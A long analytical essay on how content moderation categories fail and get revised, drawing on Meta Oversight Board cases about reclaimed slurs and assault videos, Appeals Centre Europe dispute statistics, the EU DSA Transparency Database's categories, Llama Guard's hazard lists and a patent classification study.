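
Meta's hateful conduct policy bans slurs but allows people to use them about themselves or in an empowering way, if their intention is clear. In September 2025, a user in Brazil posted a carousel of nine images honouring older lesbian couples. Its text criticised the common habit of describing such relationships as close friendships. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a slur for lesbians that many Brazilian lesbians now use with pride.

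Meta removed one of the other images. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* reports that Meta later admitted this image contained no slur. Meta also accepted that the carousel used the word positively, so the exception would have applied even to the images that contained it. Better wording could hardly have prevented this mistake, since the rule already allowed the post on both grounds. In The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*, the campaign group GLAAD calls instead for moderators to learn how LGBTQ people talk about themselves.

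Training is not enough if reviewers can't see the whole post. In an earlier case, a user in Argentina spread a political poem over several images, and Meta's reviewers assessed only the one with slurs in it. The rules permitted the slurs, but the Oversight Board found it "virtually impossible" for the reviewer to tell this from that image alone. The Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* recommends that reviewers see every image before they decide.

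Reviewers also need local knowledge to apply an exception. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts that Meta removed and then restored, only one of them in English. In one, an Ecuadorian user affectionately called a friend "cholo", a word that can also be used to insult indigenous people and people of mixed descent. In another, a Hindi video told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary named Udaiya Chamar, whose surname is also a caste slur. A reviewer working from a list of banned words would find a match in both posts but couldn't tell from the list that the exception applies.

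### Where an exception can fail

An escalation-only exception saves a post only if an ordinary reviewer escalates it and a specialist then applies the exception correctly. Suppose reviewers escalate 30% of the qualifying posts they see, and specialists get 80% of those right. The exception then saves 24% of the qualifying posts that come up for review. Perfect specialists would raise this to 30%, while doubling the share of qualifying posts that reviewers escalate would raise it to 48%.

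These percentages are invented, and Meta hasn't published the real ones. But the two Indian cases show that either step can fail. In 2022 no reviewer escalated the video, and an employee found it by chance. In 2025 the video reached specialists, who made the wrong decision. Guidance about when to escalate would have helped in the first case but not in the second, where the specialists needed a definition of "sensational".

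The 2023 wording still gave specialists a specific ground for leaving up footage of an assault. Before, they had only an allowance that they used 68 times in a year. The wording also gave the Board conditions to check the removal of the Indian bus video against, and Meta reversed that removal because the video met them. The breast cancer exception served the same purpose when Meta restored all 15 posts. But an exception that works only after an appeal to an outside body helps very few people, and it may help them too late. Meta restored the first breast cancer post after its campaign had ended.

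The Board's proposed change from "touching" to "other forms of sexual violence" would fill a gap, but on its own it probably wouldn't have kept the Brazilian bus video online. The exception would still apply only to escalated posts, and the Board describes no referral to specialists in that case before the Board became involved. Reviewers would have had to know that such a video might qualify. Meta would also have had to change its internal guidance on creepshots, which could still have required reviewers to remove the video.

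## What appeal statistics can and cannot show

The Oversight Board's cases can't show how often platforms misapply a good rule or how often they correctly apply a rule that lacks a necessary distinction. Appeals look promising for counting both, because the European Union now has independent bodies that review disputes between users and platforms and publish the results.

One of them is Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Users can ask it, free of charge, to review a removed post, a suspended account or a post they think the platform should have removed. Its decisions don't bind the platforms.

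### A year of disputes

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year, and 12,400 of them were eligible for review. By the end of March it had made more than 10,200 decisions:

- It reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases.
- It reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases.
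- It ruled for the user by default in 7,378 cases because the platform didn't send the content.

Platforms lost 59% of the reviewed cases. They lost 52% of those about removed posts, 63% of those about posts left up and 35% of the much smaller number about suspended accounts. The rates also vary by policy area:

| Policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
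| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 22 of 36 (61%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 10 of 18 (56%) | not listed |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
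| Violent and graphic content | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 (0%) | 96 of 310 (31%) |
| Paid content and advertising | not listed | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Many of the counts are small. Even if the 18 self-harm removals were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The restricted goods figures are more informative because the Centre disagreed with platforms in only one direction, which suggests that platforms enforce those rules too strictly. For hate speech, the Centre disagreed more often with decisions to leave posts up.

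### Which cases reach a reviewer

The share of decisions overturned is not the platform's error rate, because users choose which decisions to dispute. Someone whose harmless post disappears has more reason to complain than a spammer does. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, and let k be how many times likelier a wrongly removed post is to reach a reviewer than a correctly removed one. If the reviewer is always right, then:

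share overturned = k·e / (k·e + 1 − e)

A result of 52% fits an error rate of 20% if k is about 4, 5% if k is about 21, and 1% if k is about 107. We can't tell which error rate is closest to the truth, because we can't work out k from the Centre's figures.

Platforms' own error figures look far better than the appeal figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook put the precision of its automated moderation at 96%, meaning about 4% of the content it acted on broke no rule. The Centre overturned 187 of the 341 Facebook removals it reviewed, or 55%. Both figures could be right if wrongly removed posts were about 29 times as likely to reach the Centre as correctly removed ones.

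Facebook's figure is hard to check, though, and platforms may measure different things. YouTube reported that its automated moderation caught 0.15% of violating content from users but 99.96% of violating ads. A gap that wide may come from how YouTube calculated the two figures.

The mix of complainants also affects the Centre's results. Three organisations that submitted disputes about hate speech account for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,150 reviewed cases about posts left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of their cases. Hate speech makes up two thirds of all the reviewed cases about posts left up. Without it, the overturn rate falls from 63% to 48%.

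Some obvious mistakes may never reach the Centre because platforms correct them first. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) therefore treats out-of-court reversals as evidence about decisions that a platform had already upheld. These internal reversals probably lower the share of decisions that outside bodies overturn, while users' choice of which cases to appeal raises it.

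Platforms also influence which cases get a proper review, because they decide whether to send the content. If they don't send it, the Centre rules against them by default without seeing it, so a default ruling isn't evidence of a moderation mistake. Counting defaults as overturned decisions would raise the platforms' loss rate from 59% to 88%. Among removals alone, about two thirds of nearly 1,800 decisions were defaults. The share of these removals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to about 84%, if they were wrong in every one.

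Changes from one year to the next are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlaps with the earlier figures by six months. The Centre received 43,000 disputes in that period and overturned about three quarters of the decisions it reviewed. Platforms' decisions may have got worse, but the mix of cases was also changing. Fraud had become the most common subject of eligible disputes by March 2026, and the Centre had been overturning 80% of the decisions it reviewed that left suspected scams up.

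Making it easier to complain could change the mix of complaints again. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People with weaker cases may then bother to report them, and the share of decisions overturned could fall even if moderation doesn't improve.

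### What an overturned decision means

The Centre checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including their exceptions. When it overturns a removal, it has usually found that the platform misapplied a category by treating a post as a violation when the rules allowed it. The Centre can also be wrong, or a vague rule may have more than one reasonable reading.

Sometimes a decision is overturned because the platform chose the wrong response. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March. The Centre could correct the response because Meta's nudity policy already provided for the adults-only restriction. If the policy had required removal, the Centre would have had to uphold the removal.

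Appeal statistics can also hide a missing distinction in a rule, because a removal that correctly applies a bad rule counts as upheld. Removing a 2022 video of an assault in India would have counted this way, since Meta's policy prohibited the video at the time. The 118 nudity removals that the Centre upheld could include posts that deserved an exception, or none. Faults in the rules could therefore have caused anywhere from zero to about 48% of all the removals it reviewed.

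The same problem affects posts left up. The Centre upheld 214 of 310 decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. Some of those who complained may have misunderstood the rules, while others may have found harmful posts that the rules don't cover. The Centre does not include general observations about policy in its decisions, so its statistics don't separate the two groups.

### The reasons platforms report

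The Digital Services Act's public database of moderation decisions is another large source of data. Each entry is a copy of the statement of reasons that the platform must give the user, and it needs one main category. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists fourteen substantive ones:

- animal welfare
- consumer information infringements
- cyber violence
- cyber violence against women
- data protection and privacy violations
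- illegal or harmful speech
- intellectual property infringements
- negative effects on civic discourse or elections
- protection of minors
- risk for public security
- scams and fraud
- self-harm
- unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products
- violence

It also lists two residual categories, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" and one for reports that don't specify the type of illegal content. Ranucci and colleagues count a third, "not captured by any high-level category".

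Platforms can add keywords such as "nudity", but they don't have to. Until July 2025, the list of categories included "pornography or sexualized content". The Commission dropped that category without saying what should replace it, so a platform that removes a breast examination photo under its nudity rule has no obvious choice except "other violation".

A separate field records whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that 99.8% of the statements it analysed cited the platform's terms. A platform that removes a post under its own self-harm rule cites its terms and can still choose "self-harm" as the category. Ranucci and colleagues mistakenly describe the 99.8% as the share in the residual category.

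The residual category, "other violation", was nevertheless the most commonly reported violation in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* in September 2026, when the database contained 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months. But Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that most statements come from Google Shopping and concern product listings. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how social networks classify posts.

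### How the residual category competes with the others

In their October 2026 study, Ranucci and colleagues examined whether the categories fit platforms' rules. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 services and split them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. GPT-4.1 then compared each passage with all seventeen categories, using 20 worked examples. It could assign several categories to a passage but had to quote the text that supported each one.

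Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) were to "other violation". The next most common category, intellectual property, received 753. The model often assigned "other violation" to passages that also received a substantive category, such as scams (352 times), intellectual property (313) and unsafe products (263). The other two residual categories received only 36 assignments between them.

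These counts are weak evidence because the model assigned categories too freely. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers and agreed with only 30% of its assignments, and with only 12% for "other violation". The researcher could also have been wrong, so the low agreement doesn't show how often the model was. The overlap in the Commission's published keywords is better evidence because anyone can check it.

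The study also suggests why platforms choose "other violation" so often. The fourteen substantive categories describe harms, while many platform rules concern who may open an account or how a seller must prove its identity. Wikipedia's rules matched only two of the fourteen. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second mandatory field for the kind of rule, so that platforms would not have to describe an account requirement as a harm.

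Even a perfect count of residual labels such as "other" would not measure how often moderation is wrong. Platforms choose an EU category to report a decision, but they may have used much finer categories to make it. They can also choose "other" for mundane reasons. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that about 83% of YouTube's statements had the keyword "other" because the company hadn't finished matching its rules to the EU's list.

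The records are also incomplete. YouTube reported that it took about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 matching statements in the database. The database leaves out the posts themselves for privacy reasons, so researchers can't check whether a label or a response was right.

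### Labelling the same posts twice

A study could measure missing distinctions directly by taking a random sample of a platform's decisions and having reviewers judge each post twice. First they would apply the platform's rules, including its internal guidance, and record both the label and the response. Then they would set the rules aside and choose the response they think is right from a list that includes warnings, age limits and removal. The sample should include posts that the platform left up, because a missing distinction can also keep harmful posts up.

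Comparing these answers with what the platform did would separate most of the faults:

| Platform's response | Response under the rules | Response reviewers think right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Remove | Remove | No fault |
| Remove | Leave up | Leave up | Misapplied category |
| Remove | Remove | Leave up | Missing distinction or fixed response |
| Leave up | Remove | Leave up | The platform broke a bad rule and got a good result |

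Researchers would compare all the posts that belong under a label to tell whether the label misses a distinction or the response it requires is wrong. Suppose the rules require a platform to remove 100 nude images. If reviewers would put nearly all of them behind an age limit, the label is probably adequate and the response is wrong. If reviewers would remove 90 and leave up 10 medical images, the rules lack a distinction.

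Reviewers will also disagree for reasons unrelated to the rules. If two groups applying the same rules chose different responses for 10% of posts, a 10% gap between the rules and the reviewers' own judgement would be weak evidence of a problem. The study should measure this ordinary disagreement first. It should also use different people for the two rounds, or vary the order, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Several people should judge each post, including some from the groups it affects, because even careful reviewers can disagree about the right response.

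A sample of 2,000 removals would be enough for a useful overall estimate. If the rules were at fault in 40 of them, the estimate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. As with the audit that the Oversight Board proposed, researchers would need to draw extra posts on rare subjects such as breast cancer, and they could give each of these posts less weight in the overall estimate.

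Outside researchers would need access to the posts, but a platform could begin without outside help. Meta already has people label samples to estimate how much violating content remains on its services, and it could ask them the second question too. Appeals Centre Europe could do the same with the disputes it reviews. Those disputes are not a random sample, so they would not give an overall rate, but the 1,193 decisions it upheld would be a good place to look for posts that the rules handle badly.

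## How category schemes get revised

A list of posts that the rules handle badly is useful only if it reaches somebody who can change the rules. The people who notice a missing distinction usually can't. A cancer charity has no say over Meta's nudity policy, and the school district in Austin couldn't edit Waymo's software. A complaint like theirs can lead to a revision by several routes:

| Route | Who notices the gap | Who may change the scheme | What has to be redone | Time in a documented case |
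|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling by a review body | A user who appeals, then the Oversight Board | Meta | Rule text, reviewers' instructions, sometimes classifiers | 14 months from an assault video in India to a new exception |
| Crash investigation or recall | Police, school districts, federal investigators | The manufacturer, sometimes under orders from a regulator | Software and road tests | Under eight weeks from Waymo's first linked citation to the last vehicle updated |
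| New release of a guard model | The developer, customers, outside testers | The developer | Training labels, the model, customers' settings | Less than a year for Llama Guard to go from six categories to 14 |
| Regulator's revised form | Researchers, platforms, the regulator | The European Commission | Each platform's matching of its own rules to the form | Under two years from the first list to its replacement |
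| Operator's own audit | Staff who read "other" cases and appeals | The operator | Labels for the cases that need a new category, then the model | About a year between Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 schemes |

These times start from different events, so they don't show which route is fastest. Waymo's period starts with a citation and ends with a software update that didn't stop the violations. An operator may also act before investigators finish. Uber had revised its software by September 2018, but the NTSB didn't publish its findings on the Tempe crash until 2019.

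The amount of relabelling depends on the kind of change. If a developer merges two categories, a program can convert the old labels. If the developer splits one, somebody has to review the old cases, because the label "violence or hate" doesn't show which of the two a post contained. A platform with a policy-conditioned model can edit the policy text instead of retraining the model, but it still needs relabelled cases to test the edit.

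A regulator can also make gaps easier to notice without changing any category. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that Meta settled a case under the Digital Services Act and avoided a fine by moving to two-click reporting.

### What the Oversight Board can order

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a breast cancer post, but it can only recommend changes to the rule or classifier that removed it. Meta has committed to answering each recommendation publicly within 60 days, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

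The Oversight Board wanted Meta to create a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content, with its own rules on labels and disclosure. Meta refused in May 2026. In September, a Board ruling forced Facebook to take down deepfakes of a local politician in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The ruling also came with nine recommendations, but Meta was free to reject all of them.

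Rulings on posts are fairly quick compared with policy changes. The Oversight Board and Meta took an average of 74 days to decide and carry out the first cases, compared with the 90-day limit in the Board's bylaws. The small number of cases limits revision more than the time each one takes. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024 and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. The Board picks cases partly for what they reveal about Meta's rules, so a gap that affects many people is more likely to be reviewed than this ratio suggests, though one that affects a few hundred may never come up.

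Critics want a body with more power. Dawn quotes Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who thinks an effective oversight body would have to be much bigger and faster, and able to change how Meta's platforms work. The Board acknowledges "frustrations" and times when it did not have the impact it hoped for.

### Two ways of counting "implemented"

The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025 and sorted them by how much evidence Meta had published:

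| The Board's assessment, 18 August 2025 | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done the work or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed the recommendation | 72 | 23% |

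These add up to 315. The other two may have been waiting for Meta's first reply, a separate category in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*.

The Board's headline figure for the same set is 74%, which covers recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on or describes as existing practice. (The first four rows of the table add up to 77%, and the annual report doesn't explain the difference.) In December 2025, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Unless Meta finished a great deal of work that autumn, the 75%, like the 74%, must include work in progress. The share with published proof of at least partial implementation was 34%.

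Meta had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix gives the status of 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations. Meta lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as closed without further updates. Meta counts a recommendation as complete when it has done what it promised in its own response, which may be only part of what the Board asked for.

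For example, the Board asked Meta to move its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" from the bullying policy to the adult sexual exploitation policy, and would count the recommendation as implemented once the ban had moved. Meta had said it didn't expect to move the ban because the two policies address different harms. In October 2025, it instead clarified that the exploitation policy covers AI-generated nude images and apps that create them. Meta marked the recommendation complete, but its update doesn't show that the ban was moved.

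The appendix also suggests that changes to the rules themselves are the slowest. Meta had completed eight of 16 entries about transparency (50%) and seven of 30 about enforcement (23%), but only six of 43 about policy (14%). Some of the policy recommendations were only a few months old, which lowers the policy completion rate, and not all of them concern categories.

Technical work doesn't explain all of the delay. The Board asked Meta to publish an exception in its internal rules that allows some images of bare-chested Indigenous women. Publishing it requires no new labels or training, yet Meta said in August 2025 that it was assessing feasibility and was still doing so in June 2026. Meta was also still assessing a proposed exception for people who post footage of non-sexual child abuse to condemn it. The proposed exception, like the 2023 one for sexual harassment, would apply only on escalation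 and only if nobody could identify the victim.

Other distinctions are hard to put into words. The Board wanted Meta to explain how a "graphic depiction" of child sexual abuse differs from clinical or legal language about it, so that people could report on abuse. Meta agreed and consulted experts, but found no clear threshold for what counts as "explicit" and no accepted list of clinical terms. At the end of 2025, Meta was still finishing internal changes to the policy.

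### Users' explanations as evidence

A user in the United States adapted a meme to mock two contradictory claims, that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians deserved it. Meta removed the post as hate speech, but a majority of the Oversight Board thought it fell under the exception for content that condemns hatred. In 2021, in one of its early recommendations, the Board asked Meta to let users point to such an exception when they appeal, which gave Meta a new source of information about its own rules.

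Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* dates the resulting feature to August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram, about two years after the recommendation. The feature lets users explain the nature of their post, whichever policy Meta applied. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals, which the Board describes as appeals against removals for hateful conduct. The Board reports that 80% of the users added context.

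Most of these explanations probably concern exceptions that already exist. If a user writes that a post was satire and Meta restores it, the reviewer or classifier misapplied a category. Rejected appeals are more useful for finding missing distinctions. Suppose a reviewer believes a woman's explanation that she filmed a man on a bus to warn other passengers, but has to reject her appeal because no exception covers the video. A hundred similar explanations would be a good reason to write an exception. Meta could sample rejected appeals, group the explanations by subject and ask policy staff which groups they would have wanted to allow.

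The explanations are easy to fake, so the number of users who claim satire doesn't reliably measure how many posts were satirical. They also come only from people who appealed after Meta removed their posts. Harmful posts that the rules fail to cover produce no such appeals, so Meta would have to look for them in rejected user reports.

Meta also uses successful appeals to detect errors in its image banks. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and its systems then remove every copy. In 2022 the Board found that Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. Meta has since built a mechanism that detects a "spike" in wrongful removals and removes the image responsible from the bank. The Board later asked for a similar mechanism for symbols linked to dangerous organisations, and Meta was still assessing the request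 in June 2026.

An alarm based on volume works well for detecting wrongful removals of a popular cartoon, but it may miss the removal of 15 unrelated breast cancer posts in 11 countries. Awareness campaigns are predictable, so Meta could check for wrongful removals while they run. In January 2026, Meta agreed to share what it does to prevent such removals during periods such as Eating Disorders Awareness Week.

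### Llama Guard and the MLCommons list

Developers can revise a classifier's categories when they release a new version. Later versions of Meta's Llama Guard, for example, follow a public list of hazards maintained by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

| Version | Categories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 6 | Violence and hate share a category, as do all kinds of sexual content |
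| Llama Guard 2 | 11 | Separates violent crimes from hate, and child exploitation from other sexual content |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Adds defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 13 | Leaves out code interpreter abuse and widens privacy |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Keeps the list of Llama Guard 3 |

The second version made the splits that Nvidia's team had wanted, but it also removed some distinctions. The first version had separate categories for guns and for controlled substances. In the later lists, these fall under broader categories of crime.

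*aiXamine* (2025) lists three categories added in Llama Guard 3: defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. The first two completed its coverage of the 13 hazards that MLCommons then listed. Meta added the third for chatbots that can call tools, according to *DIESEL* (2024). It covers attempts to crash the system that runs a chatbot's code or to break out of it. This addition came from a change in the products, since few developers would have needed such a category before chatbots could run code.

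Adding a category was easier than enabling the model to apply it. A false statement about a living person looks much like a true one, and a guard model may have no way to check which it is. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes a compact version of the model, acknowledges that applying the defamation, intellectual property and elections categories may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter a lot. A developer who sees "elections" on the list could easily expect more protection than the model provides.

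Version 1.0 of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has 12 hazard categories, with no separate one for elections. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a thirteenth, covering elections and disinformation, as still unstable, so the paper's classifier leaves it out. The classifier also leaves out code interpreter abuse, because the system it protects can't run code.

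The same classifier reduces the AILuminate list to seven categories, two of which go beyond the standard. The developers merged hazards when there was too little public training data for a separate category, as with child sexual abuse and weapons, or when two hazards had similar features, as with defamation and hate. This partly restores the broad categories that Llama Guard abandoned. Fewer categories may suit a small model that runs on ordinary processors, but a platform that needs to respond differently to defamation and hate can't use the classifier's output to tell them apart.

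None of the Llama Guard revisions addressed the gap that Egal and Taskin found for children who disclose abuse. The definitions they quote from Llama Guard 3 and 4 all begin with "Responses that" and then describe something a chatbot must not produce. A new category written this way would describe another kind of bad answer, so to cover a child who needs help, Meta would have to change how it defines categories as well as which ones it lists.

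### A revision that removed distinctions

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and relaxed it. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said its earlier efforts had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta gave no examples or error rates.

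The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) sets out how some of the rules changed. For calls to exclude people from a place or activity because of their gender, Meta's instructions were:

| Exclusion from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Health and support groups | Leave up | Leave up |
| Sports | Leave up, under internal guidance | Leave up, under the public rule |
| Bathrooms | Leave up only if a specialist team agrees | Leave up, under the public rule |
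| Spaces and services outside the exceptions | Remove | Remove |

Reviewers no longer have to separate posts about bathrooms from posts about sports, which makes the rule simpler to apply. Users can also now read two exceptions that Meta had kept internal. But specialists no longer look at the bathroom posts, so nobody with more time or context checks whether one of them targets a particular person.

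Meta also deleted a rule against "statements denying existence", such as a claim that a protected group does not or should not exist. Unless another rule covers such a statement, the policy now groups it with ordinary permitted speech. In its rules on insults, by contrast, Meta added a distinction that removed a protection. It still prohibits many insults based on protected characteristics but now exempts allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation.

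The Board considered the changes in two cases from the United States. In one video, a woman confronts a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom. The other shows a transgender girl winning a race, with a caption that calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Meta had left both up. The Board's members all agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct policy, but they disagreed about whether the posts broke the old one.

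The majority found that neither post contained a direct attack, called for exclusion, or denied a group's existence. Meta had argued that saying a person doesn't belong to a group is different from saying the group doesn't exist. A minority thought both posts broke the old rules on exclusion and denying existence, because their overall point was to reject transgender women and girls as such.

The majority's reading implies that deleting the rule made no difference to these two posts, while the minority's implies that Meta failed to enforce a rule that protected the people in the videos and then abolished it. The wording alone doesn't show how much protection the revision removed. A sample of posts that reviewers took down under the deleted rule would be better evidence, since it would show how they applied the rule.

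The case also shows how much faster an operator can change its rules than an outside body can respond. The Board published its decision in April 2025, more than three months after the revision, and criticised Meta for not disclosing what human rights checks it had made beforehand. It asked the company to identify and reduce any harm to LGBTQIA+ people and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing both requests, and listed both as in progress a year later.

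### What revision does to people who search

People learn where to find things in a category scheme, and revising the scheme can make that knowledge outdated. Hötte, Barbieri and Jee (2026), in *Classification as Search Infrastructure*, measured this effect in patents. Before granting a patent, an examiner searches for similar earlier inventions and cites the relevant ones. Examiners rely heavily on classification codes for this search, and a patent can have several codes.

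The study covers the green technology codes that the US patent office began using in 2013 and that went through a major revision in 2020. Hötte and colleagues matched patents whose codes changed with similar green patents whose codes did not, then measured how soon after the change an examiner first cited each one. The inventions stayed the same, so a difference between the groups may come from the codes.

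| Change | Rate of first citation by examiners |
|---|---|
| New green category created (2013) | 25% higher |
| Code added to the established scheme (2020) | 13% lower |
| Code added that brings a patent into the green category for the first time (2020) | 15% lower |
| Code deleted, with another green code remaining (2020) | 14% higher |
| Code replaced (2020) | No detectable effect |

A 25% higher rate means that if examiners would otherwise have cited 4% of the still-uncited patents in a given month, they cited 5%. Hötte and colleagues explain the pattern by how each change affects examiners' effort. Without a green category, examiners have to guess which technical branches might contain a relevant invention, and creating the category removes that work. Each code added later gives them another place to look and changes the scheme that experienced examiners have learned. Deleting an overlapping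 code leaves fewer places to search.

The finding about deletion is less secure than the one about creation. Patents that lost a code already differed somewhat from the comparison group before the revision. Deletion also came with 12% more citations from examiners, while creation changed only the timing of those citations.

The results apply more directly to people who work around safety classifiers, such as investigators who look up past decisions or policy staff who search for similar cases, than to moderators or guard models. A moderator has to choose one policy for a post, while a patent examiner looks for similar patents, and a guard model does not keep using the old categories out of habit once its developer retrains it. The results support adding a category where none exists and removing overlaps in an established scheme. The EU's "other violation" category, with its sub-categories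 for nudity and age limits, is an obvious candidate for such cleanup.

### Comparing figures across a revision

Hötte and colleagues also warn that a trend in patent data may reflect changes in the codes as well as in technology. Safety statistics have the same problem. For example, reports of "other violation" could have risen after the European Commission dropped its pornography category, without any change in what platforms removed.

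A label can also keep its name while its meaning changes. In Llama Guard 3 Vision, an answer that tries to identify a real person in a picture counts as a privacy violation, even if it names the wrong person. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) notes that the text-only versions did not treat identification from images this way. A company that switched from a text-only version to the vision version could record more privacy violations even if its users behaved the same.

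One remedy is to label the same sample of cases under both schemes and calculate a ratio:

comparability ratio = cases in the category under the new scheme / cases in the category under the old scheme

Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts for hate in the quarter before it narrowed its rule and 700 in the quarter after. Reviewers apply the new rule to the first 1,000 and find that 800 still break it. The narrower rule therefore explains 200 of the 300 fewer removals. The other 100 need another explanation, such as fewer hateful posts or weaker detection. If the new rule also prohibited things that the old one allowed, reviewers would also have to check posts that the platform had left up.

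Even this calculation would be hard to apply to Meta's January 2025 changes. Meta narrowed its rules and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations at the same time, so a fall in removals could come from the narrower rules, the reduced scanning or a change in what people posted. The revised rules also apply to everything already on the platform, so a post from 2023 can become permitted without anyone looking at it again.

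Another option is to measure something that doesn't depend on the labels. The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", used to cause more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the Board's staff counted public posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. News from the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word, so comparing it with related words that the old rule didn't affect would have been a stronger test.
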